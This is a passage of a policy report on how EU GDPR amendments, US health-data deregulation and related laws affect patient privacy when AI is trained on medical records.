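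Each of these statements came with a reassurance. The June draft records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken protections, and Byrne promised to keep established policy goals. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, spoke of "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". The June draft also uses competitiveness to defend regulation, describing the EU's digital laws as potentially "a powerful source of competitive advantage", much as Vogel's exporters came to see strict standards. The language therefore doesn't show which safeguards would go, so the provisions have to be compared one by one.

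### The provisions, draft by draft

Cyprus presented five drafts between January and June. The table follows the provisions that matter most for AI and health data.

| Provision | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Council draft, February 2026 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council mandate, 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the person | Change dropped | Definition kept; separate article on coded data | Definition kept; Article 25a treats coded data as non-personal for a third party that can't identify the person |
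| Who sets the criteria for coded data | The Commission (Article 41a) | Commission's power dropped | EDPB, through an opinion | EDPB |
| Definition of scientific research | New, broad definition | Dropped | No return reported | No return reported |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c, with specific safeguards | Still in the text | Article removed; a recital covers the subject | Back as Article 88bis, with fewer specific safeguards |
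| Leftover special category data in AI training | New exception to the Article 9 ban | Still in the text | Presidency still revising the Article 9 exceptions | Exception kept for incidental, leftover data |
| Fully automated decisions | Article 22 rewritten to allow more of them | Dropped | No return reported | No return reported |

The entries on research and automated decisions are less certain than the rest. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, lists both among the changes that Cyprus removed in February. White's account of the October mandate mentions neither, which suggests that they stayed out. But the drafts changed a lot between February and October, and by June the Council was amending fourteen articles of the GDPR.

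### When coded records stop being personal data

The Commission wanted to write into the GDPR that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if someone else can. This resembles the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in the Deloitte case, but the Commission added that the information would not become personal just because a later recipient could identify the person.

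Suppose a hospital sends an AI company 50,000 coded scans and keeps the key that links them to patients. If the company has no realistic way to identify the patients, the court's ruling may already put the scans outside the GDPR while the company holds them. Now suppose the company sells the scans to an insurer that has the same patients' claims and could match them to the scans by date. Under the Commission's wording, the company could have argued that it had never handled personal data and that only the insurer had any duties to the patients.

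The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in their Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 11 February. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports. Nine days later Cyprus circulated a first draft without it. France and Poland welcomed the deletion in written comments included in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). France supported keeping the definition as the court interprets it, and Poland was open to addressing the problem another way.

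The Council's October mandate takes another approach in a separate article on pseudonymisation (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Under that article, coded data are not personal data for a third party that can't identify the person. If the third party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data. A processor stays under the GDPR in every case.

The Council kept the definition, as ministers said, but Article 25a brought back part of what the Commission wanted. In the example, the AI company could train on the coded scans without a legal basis or an exception to the Article 9 ban, but it would need both before it sold them to the insurer. Patients would lose little compared with the court's ruling, except some flexibility, because judges can refine a ruling in a later case, while only a new law can change an article. The Council's version is still clearly better for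 patients than the Commission's, which would have left a gap in protection at the point where someone can recognise them.

The dispute over who sets the criteria for when data count as personal got less attention but may matter as much. Under the proposed Article 41a, the Commission could have specified when coded data stop being personal for some recipients. The two data protection authorities asked for the article to be deleted, and the Council agreed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, defends the article because it would have moved the decision away from the EDPB. The post describes an enforcement culture "resistant to the idea that 'personal data' has meaningful limits".

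This argument has some merit. Data protection regulators have little reason to limit what counts as personal data, and NHS England's muddled description of its own coded scans shows how much organisations need a usable test. But the Commission wrote the package to improve competitiveness, and it would have been deciding which hospital records the law covers. Under the May draft, that choice would fall to an independent body, the EDPB, whose chair must request the board's opinion on pseudonymisation within 12 months of the law's entry into force.

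### Research and automated decisions

The Commission's definition would have allowed scientific research to include technological development and work that applies existing knowledge in new ways, and to serve a commercial interest. Researchers would still have had to follow ethical standards and aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. The six factors in the EDPB's draft guidelines are stricter.

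The looser definition would have made it easier for the company that trains a lung cancer model on hospital scans to count product development as research, but the company would still have needed the basis in EU or national law that Article 9 requires. The change would therefore have mattered most in countries with a permissive research law that relies on the GDPR's definition of research, and least in countries where a committee examines every project.

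Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone. A company may make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a law allows it or a contract requires it. The Commission wanted to rewrite this protection as a list of cases where these decisions are allowed, and to confirm that a contract can require an automated decision even when a human could make it. A life insurer, for example, could have been more confident that it was allowed to refuse applicants by algorithm.

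The Commission left in place an extra safeguard for health data, Article 22(4), which lets automated decisions use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer that fed diagnoses into the algorithm would still have needed such consent or such a law. The risk to patients was indirect, because an algorithm can use details such as age, address and shopping, from which it may be possible to infer a good deal about someone's health.

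The October mandate also keeps a smaller change to breach reporting that would affect hospitals. Today an organisation must report a data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the mandate, it would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, and it would have 96 hours instead of 72. A hospital that posts one patient's clinic letter to the wrong house might no longer have to tell the regulator. Regulators use reports of such minor lapses to spot careless hospitals, so the change would weaken enforcement a little.

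### Why legitimate interest does not open hospital records

Processing health data requires both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, and the AI clause concerns only the legal basis.

To rely on legitimate interest, an organisation must meet all three conditions in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026; final version dated 10 November). Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The organisation must need the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The organisation should record its reasoning before it starts processing the data.

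Many AI developers already rely on this basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, accepts that private developers often use it to collect training data from the web, and applies the same three conditions. Article 88bis would confirm in the GDPR itself that developers may use this basis when they build or run an AI system. The clause helps with the first condition. The main legal disagreement is whether it also affects the third, since a judge might read it as a sign that legislators consider AI development especially valuable. The ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teachers' unions, warns of this kind of presumption. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test survives, because it is part of the legal basis the clause refers to.

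Even if the court reads the clause as generously as possible and the lung cancer company easily meets all three conditions, the company can't use identifiable scans on the basis of legitimate interest, because that is not among the exceptions in Article 9.

The clause will matter more for hospital data from March 2029, when the European Health Data Space will start to give permit holders an exception to Article 9. They will still need a legal basis under Article 6, which for a private company will usually be legitimate interest. That is the last general test that weighs a company's interest against the patient's, and Article 88bis would make it easier to pass. The permit, the secure environment and patients' opt-outs would still protect the records. Few people are discussing the two laws together.

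### Health data that end up in training sets

Developers can receive health data without collecting hospital records. For example, a pregnant woman who asks a general chatbot how to manage her diabetes has sent the company health data about herself. If the company trains its next model on users' conversations, legitimate interest may cover most of them but not hers, because it contains health data.

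In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 ban unless an exception applies. Read literally, the ruling makes it very hard to train a large model lawfully on conversations or web pages. The Commission therefore proposed a new, conditional exception for AI development.

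According to Cornelißen, the exception in the October mandate covers special category data only if they remain in the training data incidentally. A developer may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion isn't technically possible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Companies that build medical AI could not use this exception to obtain hospital scans, since a set of lung scans contains health data by design. The exception is aimed at general models, and how much it permits depends on how well developers filter out health data. If a training set contained a million messages about users' illnesses and the filter caught 95% of them, the developer could lawfully train on the other 50,000 until it noticed them. By then the model might have memorised some, and removing a detail from a trained model is much harder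 than deleting a file.

General chatbots are the difficult case because their developers know that people often ask about symptoms, which makes it hard to call those messages accidental. Regulators would have to decide how much leftover health data is too much, and the EDPB's draft on web scraping gives some idea of what they would expect. It recommends defining what to collect in advance, filtering out some kinds of data and excluding websites that regularly contain them. A patients' forum would be an obvious site to exclude.

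In March 2026, Latvia raised a different objection in another set of comments circulated by the Council of the EU. It argued that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. A researcher who analysed the same messages with ordinary statistics would get no such exception. Latvia is right about this, and the difference is hard to explain except by the wish to help AI developers. The provision weakens the legal text because it adds an exception to a ban. But developers probably already train on such messages and hope that nobody complains, in which case little protection would be lost in practice.

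### How the AI clause came back

In the spring, the Council appeared to have abandoned the clause on legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* had already described the February draft as removing all the substance of the Commission's proposal. The draft of 15 April then dropped the clause, Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* noted that the Council had moved the idea to a recital, which can guide how courts read a law but creates no right. Noerr thought this sent the wrong signal because relying on consent for AI training is barely workable.

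Business groups opposed the Council's changes. BSA, a software industry group, published a joint statement in May complaining that the Cypriot drafts deleted key parts of the Commission's plan. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, made the same complaint in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. In June, European technology associations argued in FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) that simpler rules and strong privacy were compatible.

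Ambassadors were due to approve a mandate at the end of June. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, the vote was taken off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. AAVIT and more than 30 other associations had asked for the delay. The ambassadors' main topics earlier that month were trade secrets, an automatic consent signal for cookies, the lack of an impact assessment, and how to report cyber incidents, and did not include legitimate interest for AI.

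The clause reappeared in September in a leaked Irish draft. According to ETUCE, the draft left out the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose case brought down the Privacy Shield, called it a "land grab" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). Ambassadors discussed the package on 7 October without adopting it and approved a revised version two weeks later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

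Critics suspected Ireland's motives. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and in the week that protesters gathered in Brussels, Irish officials attended a reception hosted by Google to mark the presidency (The Brussels Times, *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks*, 2026). A presidency can influence a draft but can't adopt it. Only three governments voted against the mandate, so others must have accepted the clause or cared more about something else in the package. The heads of government had also asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026, which gave everyone a reason to settle.

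Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany had wanted an impact assessment first and objected to the rule that websites must wait four months before asking again about cookies. Cornelißen adds that it considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, wrote that the AI clause passed with Germany's support. Both accounts can be true if Germany supported the clause but rejected the package for other reasons. The votes against the mandate are not evidence that the three governments were defending patients.

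### What the critics disagree about

The regulators, noyb and EDRi opposed parts of the plan for somewhat different reasons. The regulators worried most about the definition of personal data, and the Council largely addressed their concern. EDRi welcomed the February draft but then warned, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that dangers remained. noyb is angry about the AI clause, and in *AI* (2026) it called the October vote a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

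noyb claims that the clause would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it involves AI. This goes too far. The developer would still have to show that it needs the data, the balance would still count for something, and for health data the Article 9 ban would remain. noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The October text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the duty in Article 24 to take suitable precautions, and noyb points out that both would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the reference a little more generously, as extending the right to object to AI training on any legal basis. Even so, the Commission had offered people an unconditional right to object, whereas under Article 21 a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. On this point the governments that had resisted the Commission's proposal for months ended up with a weaker text than the Commission's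 own.

Some of the criticism comes from people who are not generally opposed to AI. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued in an opinion piece cited by White that the Commission's AI provisions would create more problems than they solved. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that almost two-thirds of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The survey was small and covered only one industry, not health care, but the changes were supposed to simplify these professionals' work.

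The supporters disagree among themselves too. Truth on the Market wanted both the legitimate interest clause and the exception for leftover sensitive data. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main European association, welcomed the package in February in *Digital omnibus* (2026), but called it largely an administrative clean-up that left the rules that matter most for AI businesses unchanged. If that is right, Europe risks reducing data protection without gaining much growth.

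noyb makes a related argument about who would gain. Few European companies have as much data or money as Google or Meta, so a clause that lets everyone train on what they already hold would help the largest holders most. The technologist Robin Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, thinks that good regulation is itself a condition of competitiveness, because people and companies invest where they can trust the rules. For health AI, noyb's argument applies only in part. American companies hold most of the conversations and search histories, but European hospitals hold the scans, and the AI clause alone would not release them to anyone.

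### Parliament's turn

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Of those from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, noyb rated 248 as weakening privacy. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two camps were still far apart in October.

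Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the heads of government will miss their deadline. Negotiations with the Council can begin only then, and any line of the text could still change. The AI clause will probably survive, because the Commission and the Council now want one and Parliament would have to use bargaining power to remove it. Parliament might more easily restore the conditions that the Commission first attached, such as the unconditional right to object. The Commission's definition of personal data is much less likely to survive, since the governments have rejected it and the regulators oppose it.

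## What did US deregulation change for health data?

HHS, the US federal health department, finished two rules within a month, while the EU has argued for a year over GDPR amendments that are still not law. In October 2026, HHS reduced what medical records software must do to earn a federal certificate. In November, it changed HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which limits what hospitals may do with patients' records and gives patients a right to copies. Neither rule gives AI developers a new legal way to access hospital records without the patient's agreement.

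Several other measures matter as much for patients. Some are stricter than the rules before them, and some have no legal force yet.

| Measure | First proposed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-5, on certifying record software | December 2025 | Final, takes effect on 28 December 2026 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule changes | January 2021 | Final, hospitals must comply by July 2027 |
| Stronger HIPAA Security Rule | January 2025 | Put off to July 2027 |
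| Extra privacy for reproductive health records | 2023 | Struck down in June 2025 |
| Senate bill S.3097, on health data outside HIPAA | November 2025 | Approved in committee, awaiting a vote by the full Senate |
| Washington and Nevada health privacy laws | 2023 | In force since 2024 |
| Limits on bulk data transfers to six countries | 2024 | In force since April 2025 |

### Fewer requirements for record software

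American hospitals and doctors keep patients' records in commercial software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a programme that certifies these products against 60 criteria. Certification is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to seek it because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

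In December 2025, HHS proposed a rule known as HTI-5 that would have removed 34 of the 60 health IT certification criteria and revised 7 (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule removes 14, revises 7 and leaves 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC "significantly scaled back its approach" (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

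The most important rollback for patients concerned privacy and security. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the privacy and security criteria among those that HHS wanted to remove. These 13 criteria cover basics such as log-in controls, a record of who opened which file, automatic time-outs and encryption. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* that HHS's reason for choosing them was not that it cared less about safeguarding health information. There is a reasonable case for removing them, since HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to protect records whatever software they buy. But a small practice can't turn on an audit log if its software doesn't have one.

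Pennic reports that the final rule preserves the basic privacy and security requirements. If ONC kept all 13 of these criteria, they make up about two-thirds of the 20 that it proposed to cut but then kept. ONC therefore did not adopt the part of HTI-5 that could have done the most harm to confidentiality.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software companies, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that worried it, though it did not name the security criteria. It also welcomed ONC's decision to delay changes to the federal rules against information blocking, the practice of obstructing lawful access to electronic records, so the old rules still apply. HHS had proposed to state that lawful "access" includes access by autonomous AI systems, and to narrow an exception for requests that a company considers infeasible.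 Those changes would have helped AI companies with a legal right to records get them out of other companies' systems. The vendors had an obvious commercial interest in cheaper certification and much less interest in opening their systems to rivals' software.

### What hospitals will no longer learn about predictive tools

Certified record software often includes tools that predict what will happen to a patient, such as sepsis alerts, which warn nurses that someone may be developing a dangerous reaction to an infection. From January 2025, developers who supplied such a tool with certified software had to give users access to 31 facts about it, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performed in tests. Developers also had to manage the tool's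 risks and keep the information up to date. HTI-5 ends all these duties from 28 December.

Suppose a developer trained a sepsis alert on adults at large university hospitals. Previously, a children's hospital could have learned this from the source attributes before buying the tool and decided to test it on its own patients first. The hospital can still ask, but the developer has no federal duty to answer, and a small rural hospital has less power to insist than a chain of fifty hospitals.

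ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, so it mattered little whether clinicians read the information during treatment. This answers ONC's first reason well. The third is also weak, because many of the tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

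The second reason is that the savings are modest compared with the loss of the only federal requirement that made developers describe these tools to the hospitals that use them. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but this is the present value of savings that continue forever. Pennic gives the yearly equivalent as $108.1 million, spread over the whole industry and every part of the rule. Removing the source attributes accounts for only some of that.

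A Medicare trial called WISeR shows what regular checks on medical AI can find. In six states, contractors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records through a lawsuit showing that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six contractors in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. The source attributes probably wouldn't have covered these tools, because they belong to Medicare's contractors and not to a hospital's record system. But the case supports Nonalgorithmic's argument that somebody has to check medical AI, and HTI-5 leaves that work to hospitals.

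This removes a protection from the legal text, but it doesn't make patient records less confidential, because source attributes never limited who could train on them. Hospitals could use the attributes to see roughly what kind of data a tool had been trained on, and they were one of the few ways for outsiders to find out.

### How officials described HTI-5

HTI-5 contains some of the clearest competitiveness framing in any health data measure. The preamble to the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that an open system for exchanging health data "cements American leadership and competitiveness in the expanding digital health marketplace". It also describes future tools that would use "super intelligence" to exchange records. HHS's press release for the proposal (2025) tied it to the president's mandate to ensure "continued leadership in artificial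 intelligence".

The sentence about leadership concerns FHIR, a data format that lets different systems exchange records, and ONC wants to base its future requirements on it. It doesn't explain why hospitals should know less about a sepsis alert. None of ONC's three reasons for that change involves a foreign rival. The preamble cites two executive orders, one on deregulation in general and one on rules that restrict competition, and ONC expects competition to increase between software companies in the American market. Those companies can't easily leave, because they sell to American hospitals.

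The more ambitious proposal had the stronger AI language, yet ONC dropped more than half of that proposal's cuts. The AI framing may have helped to start the process, but it did not determine which safeguards survived. A general campaign against regulation explains most of HTI-5. Many of the 14 criteria concern old technology, so ONC would probably have found much of the list outdated regardless of the framing.

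### Faster copies for patients and their apps

HHS published the proposed HIPAA changes in January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term, as part of a programme called the Regulatory Sprint to Coordinated Care (Hall Render, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments and Electronic Signatures*, 2026). The final rule came almost six years after HHS first announced the changes (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026). ChatGPT did not exist when HHS wrote the proposal, so the race to build AI can't be the reason for it.

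HHS's stated aim was better care. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors, HHS argued that some privacy standards could slow the move to value-based care, in which insurers pay for good results instead of for each service. HHS also promised to continue protecting privacy. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who runs HHS's civil rights office, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and coordination.

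This part of the HIPAA rule gives patients a stronger right to their own records and adds to what hospitals must do, so "deregulation" is a poor name for it. A hospital will have 15 days to answer a request, down from 30. The 2021 proposal also cut the extension that hospitals can claim from 30 days to 15 and allowed it in fewer situations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Hospitals must send records to a patient's health app for free and publish their fees for other copies online (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). They must comply by 19 July 2027, and HHS estimates new costs of about $784 million in the first year (Gayed, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, 2026).

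Another part gives hospitals more freedom to share information with social services and home-care organisations to coordinate a patient's care. For example, a hospital could tell a meal-delivery charity what a discharged patient with diabetes can't eat. This helps the patient, and hospitals could already share some such information when it counted as treatment. But HIPAA doesn't usually bind a meals charity, so the information has less protection there than at the hospital. The change weakens the written rules a little, for a purpose that most patients would probably accept.

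The app transfers could affect far more records. If a woman asks her hospital to send her file to a free consumer app that explains blood tests, HIPAA doesn't cover the app's copy, just as it doesn't cover records linked to ChatGPT Health. HIPAA doesn't require the company to limit its staff's access to the file, and HHS can't investigate the company under HIPAA. If the app's privacy policy allows the company to train an AI model on her file, she agrees to that by accepting the policy, even if she hasn't read it.

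She still has some protection. Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data* lists three sources: the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, a federal rule that requires health apps to report breaches, and some state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the first two. Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* describes how the FTC fined GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to. The FTC mostly holds companies to their own promises, so a company that makes few promises has little risk of being penalized.

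Under the new rule, more records will go to apps at patients' request, faster and for free. A patient who moves her file to a careful app loses little and may understand her illness better, and refusing her the file would be a poor way to protect her. Any loss of protection will arise in practice, and it can't be observed until hospitals begin to comply.

The clearest loss of confidentiality in federal law came from a court. In April 2024 HHS issued a rule giving extra protection to reproductive health information in medical records, chiefly to stop investigators from using it against people who had obtained lawful care. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority and struck the rule down nationwide. The appeal ended that September. The dispute was about abortion and the powers of federal agencies, not economic competition.

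### The Security Rule that HHS put off

HIPAA's Security Rule, which dates from 2003, sets out how organisations must protect electronic records. It lets a hospital replace encryption with another measure if it documents a good reason. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, HHS proposed a stricter version that would have required encryption, multifactor authentication (proof of identity besides a password) and network segmentation, which stops an intruder in one system from reaching the rest. Hospitals would also have had to test their defences every year and check those of their contractors.

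The case for it was strong. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, through a remote log-in without multifactor authentication. The breach exposed information about roughly 190 million people, more than half the US population.

HHS has moved its target date for finishing the rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. HHS had received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In December 2025, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, an association of hospital technology managers, and more than 100 health systems and other providers asked HHS to withdraw it, objecting to the cost and the short time for making the changes. HHS had estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year, more than ten times its estimate for the Privacy Rule changes.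 The cost is a serious objection for a rural hospital that is already losing money, although a ransomware attack can cost a hospital much more than a second log-in step.

Patients have lost no existing protections, so the delay isn't erosion. It resembles "political drag", Vogel and Kagan's term for governments stopping short of stricter rules, except that the pressure came from hospitals at home rather than fear of foreign rivals. The hospitals weren't asking to use more data. The delay also makes ONC's decision on the certification criteria more important, because if HTI-5 had dropped the security criteria as proposed, record software would have lost its federal security requirements while hospitals were still waiting for theirs.

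### The Senate bill on apps and AI training

A bill in Congress would close part of the gap between hospitals and apps. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S.3097) in November 2025. It would protect health information based on what it reveals, regardless of who holds it. Its definition covers smartwatch readings, as well as a phone's location if it shows that the owner was seeking care.

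Under HIPRA, people could see the health data a company holds on them, correct it, move it elsewhere and have it deleted within 30 days, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. A company would need written permission to sell the data and could not give it to any government body without a warrant or similar legal order. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) adds that companies could not collect or keep more data than they reasonably need, with exceptions that include ethically reviewed research. The bill would also set a stricter test for de-identified data than HIPAA does. Deleting a fixed list of identifiers, HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, would no longer be enough, and the bill would ban re-identifying people.

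The bill's section on AI concerns HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which requires a hospital to use or disclose only the records needed for its purpose, except in cases such as treating the patient. The original bill required HHS to publish guidance on applying the standard to AI, according to a Senate HELP Committee summary. The committee's version requires binding regulations within a year of enactment and a review at least every three years. Its text covers information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model, as quoted in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026).

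HHS would have to decide what "necessary" means for a technology that tends to improve with more data. Suppose a developer trains a sepsis model on the temperature, heart rate and blood tests of 200,000 patients, and it detects 84% of cases. Adding every doctor's note, including psychiatric notes, raises that to 85%. The bill doesn't say whether "necessary" covers anything that improves the model, which would allow the developer to use the notes, or only what the model needs to work acceptably, which would not. Because the bill also uses the word "operate", HHS would have to decide how much of a patient's record a finished tool may read when it makes a prediction.

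Most of the bill would change nothing for hospitals, but its AI section also names protected health information, HIPAA's term for the records it covers. Hospitals that train AI on their own patients' records would therefore have to follow the new regulations too. The Petrie-Flom Center's article is wrong on this point, since it claims that the bill would change nothing for hospitals.

The committee also removed two notice requirements from the original bill. The first would have made companies tell people, before their product generated wellness data such as step counts, that HIPAA did not protect the data, and let them refuse. The second would have made a company that received records from a hospital at a patient's request tell the patient that HIPAA no longer applied. Budhraja, who writes for a health data company, points out that the first notice was the only duty on apps that would have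 applied without a further regulation. The second would have helped patients who use the new app transfers, many of whom will assume that HIPAA still protects their records.

The committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026 and sent it to the full Senate on 4 August, according to the record of the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026). If both chambers have not passed the bill by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and someone must introduce it again. Even if it became law on the last day of 2026, HHS would have until the middle of 2028 to write the main privacy rules, almost a year after hospitals must start sending records to apps for free.

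Those rules could also fail in court, as the 2024 rule on reproductive health did. In a Petrie-Flom Center article, the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu expects HHS to write narrow rules for that reason. But he adds that S.3097 would give HHS explicit power to write them, which it lacked for the 2024 rule. The bill gives individuals no right to sue, so enforcement would depend on HHS and the FTC.

Cassidy argued that strong privacy protections are "essential to take full advantage of modern technology", and did not present them as a competitive disadvantage. No member of the committee spoke against the bill. Alston & Bird expects resistance from digital health companies, advertising technology firms and app developers, who would have to change most.

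### State health privacy laws

Some states have passed their own health data laws without waiting for Congress. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers almost any information that links a person to a health condition, including a shop's guess that a customer is pregnant. Companies need consent to collect or share this data for anything beyond what a requested service requires, and separate signed permission to sell it. They may not set up virtual boundaries around clinics to track visitors or send them advertisements. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. The most important difference is that people in Washington can sue companies themselves, while Nevada leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

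These laws already give records in apps much of the protection that S.3097 would provide. A company that wants to train AI on a Washington resident's uploaded blood tests needs consent if the training isn't necessary for the service. The laws' reach is uncertain because courts have had few chances to interpret them. In one early case, a customer sued Amazon in February 2025, claiming that code Amazon supplied to other companies' apps collected location data that could reveal visits to health services.

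S.3097 would leave stronger state laws in place, as HIPAA does. Those state laws could still face federal pressure because the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, though a health data law is not obviously an AI law. Resistance has also come from within states, as in New York, where the legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025 and the governor vetoed it that December.

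Protection in the US therefore depends increasingly on where a patient lives. As with European rules, a national company is more likely to extend Washington State's deletion tools to all its users than the state's consent rule for AI training, because it can easily ask for consent only in states that require it.

### Records that companies may not send to China

Competition with China has made one set of federal rules much stricter. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to stop hostile governments from acquiring large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, and warned that such data could help them improve their AI. The department completed its rule in the last weeks of his term, and the Trump administration, which was repealing other rules, let it take effect in April 2025. The rule covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and companies and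 people under their control.

The rule forbids selling these buyers health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genomic data on more than 100. Sales to the same buyer over twelve months count together, so a company can't avoid the limits by splitting a sale into batches. Companies that meet federal security standards may still hire suppliers or staff linked to these countries, except where this would give access to bulk genomic data. An American company that sells such data to any other foreign buyer must bar that buyer by contract from passing the data on to the six countries. The rule exempts some research, including federally funded work and FDA-regulated clinical trials.

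The Justice Department's rule is stronger than HIPAA in one respect. HIPAA's duties end when a hospital properly de-identifies records, but the rule's limits also apply to de-identified, coded and encrypted data. Officials worried that an intelligence service could combine several data sets and identify people in them. An American data broker with enough other information could do the same, but the rule does not address that risk.

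Officials cite this rivalry when they loosen rules for American developers, but it has therefore also led to one of the strictest federal limits on health data. The limit protects patients from foreign governments more than from American companies. A hospital that de-identifies the records of 12,000 people with diabetes may not sell them to a drug developer in Beijing, but it may sell them to an AI company in California, and HIPAA does not require it to ask or tell the patients.

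## How can China open health data to AI and tighten control at once?

China also restricts the transfer of health data abroad, and its rules are older and broader than the American limits on sales to Chinese buyers. Within China, ministries want hospitals to pool their records and developers to train AI on them. The two policies are compatible because the government wants records to move easily between Chinese institutions but to leave the country only with its knowledge. *Balancing openness and control*, a report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the result as "managed openness". How well patients' own rights are protected inside China is a separate question that is harder to answer from abroad.

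### One set of scans in Shanghai

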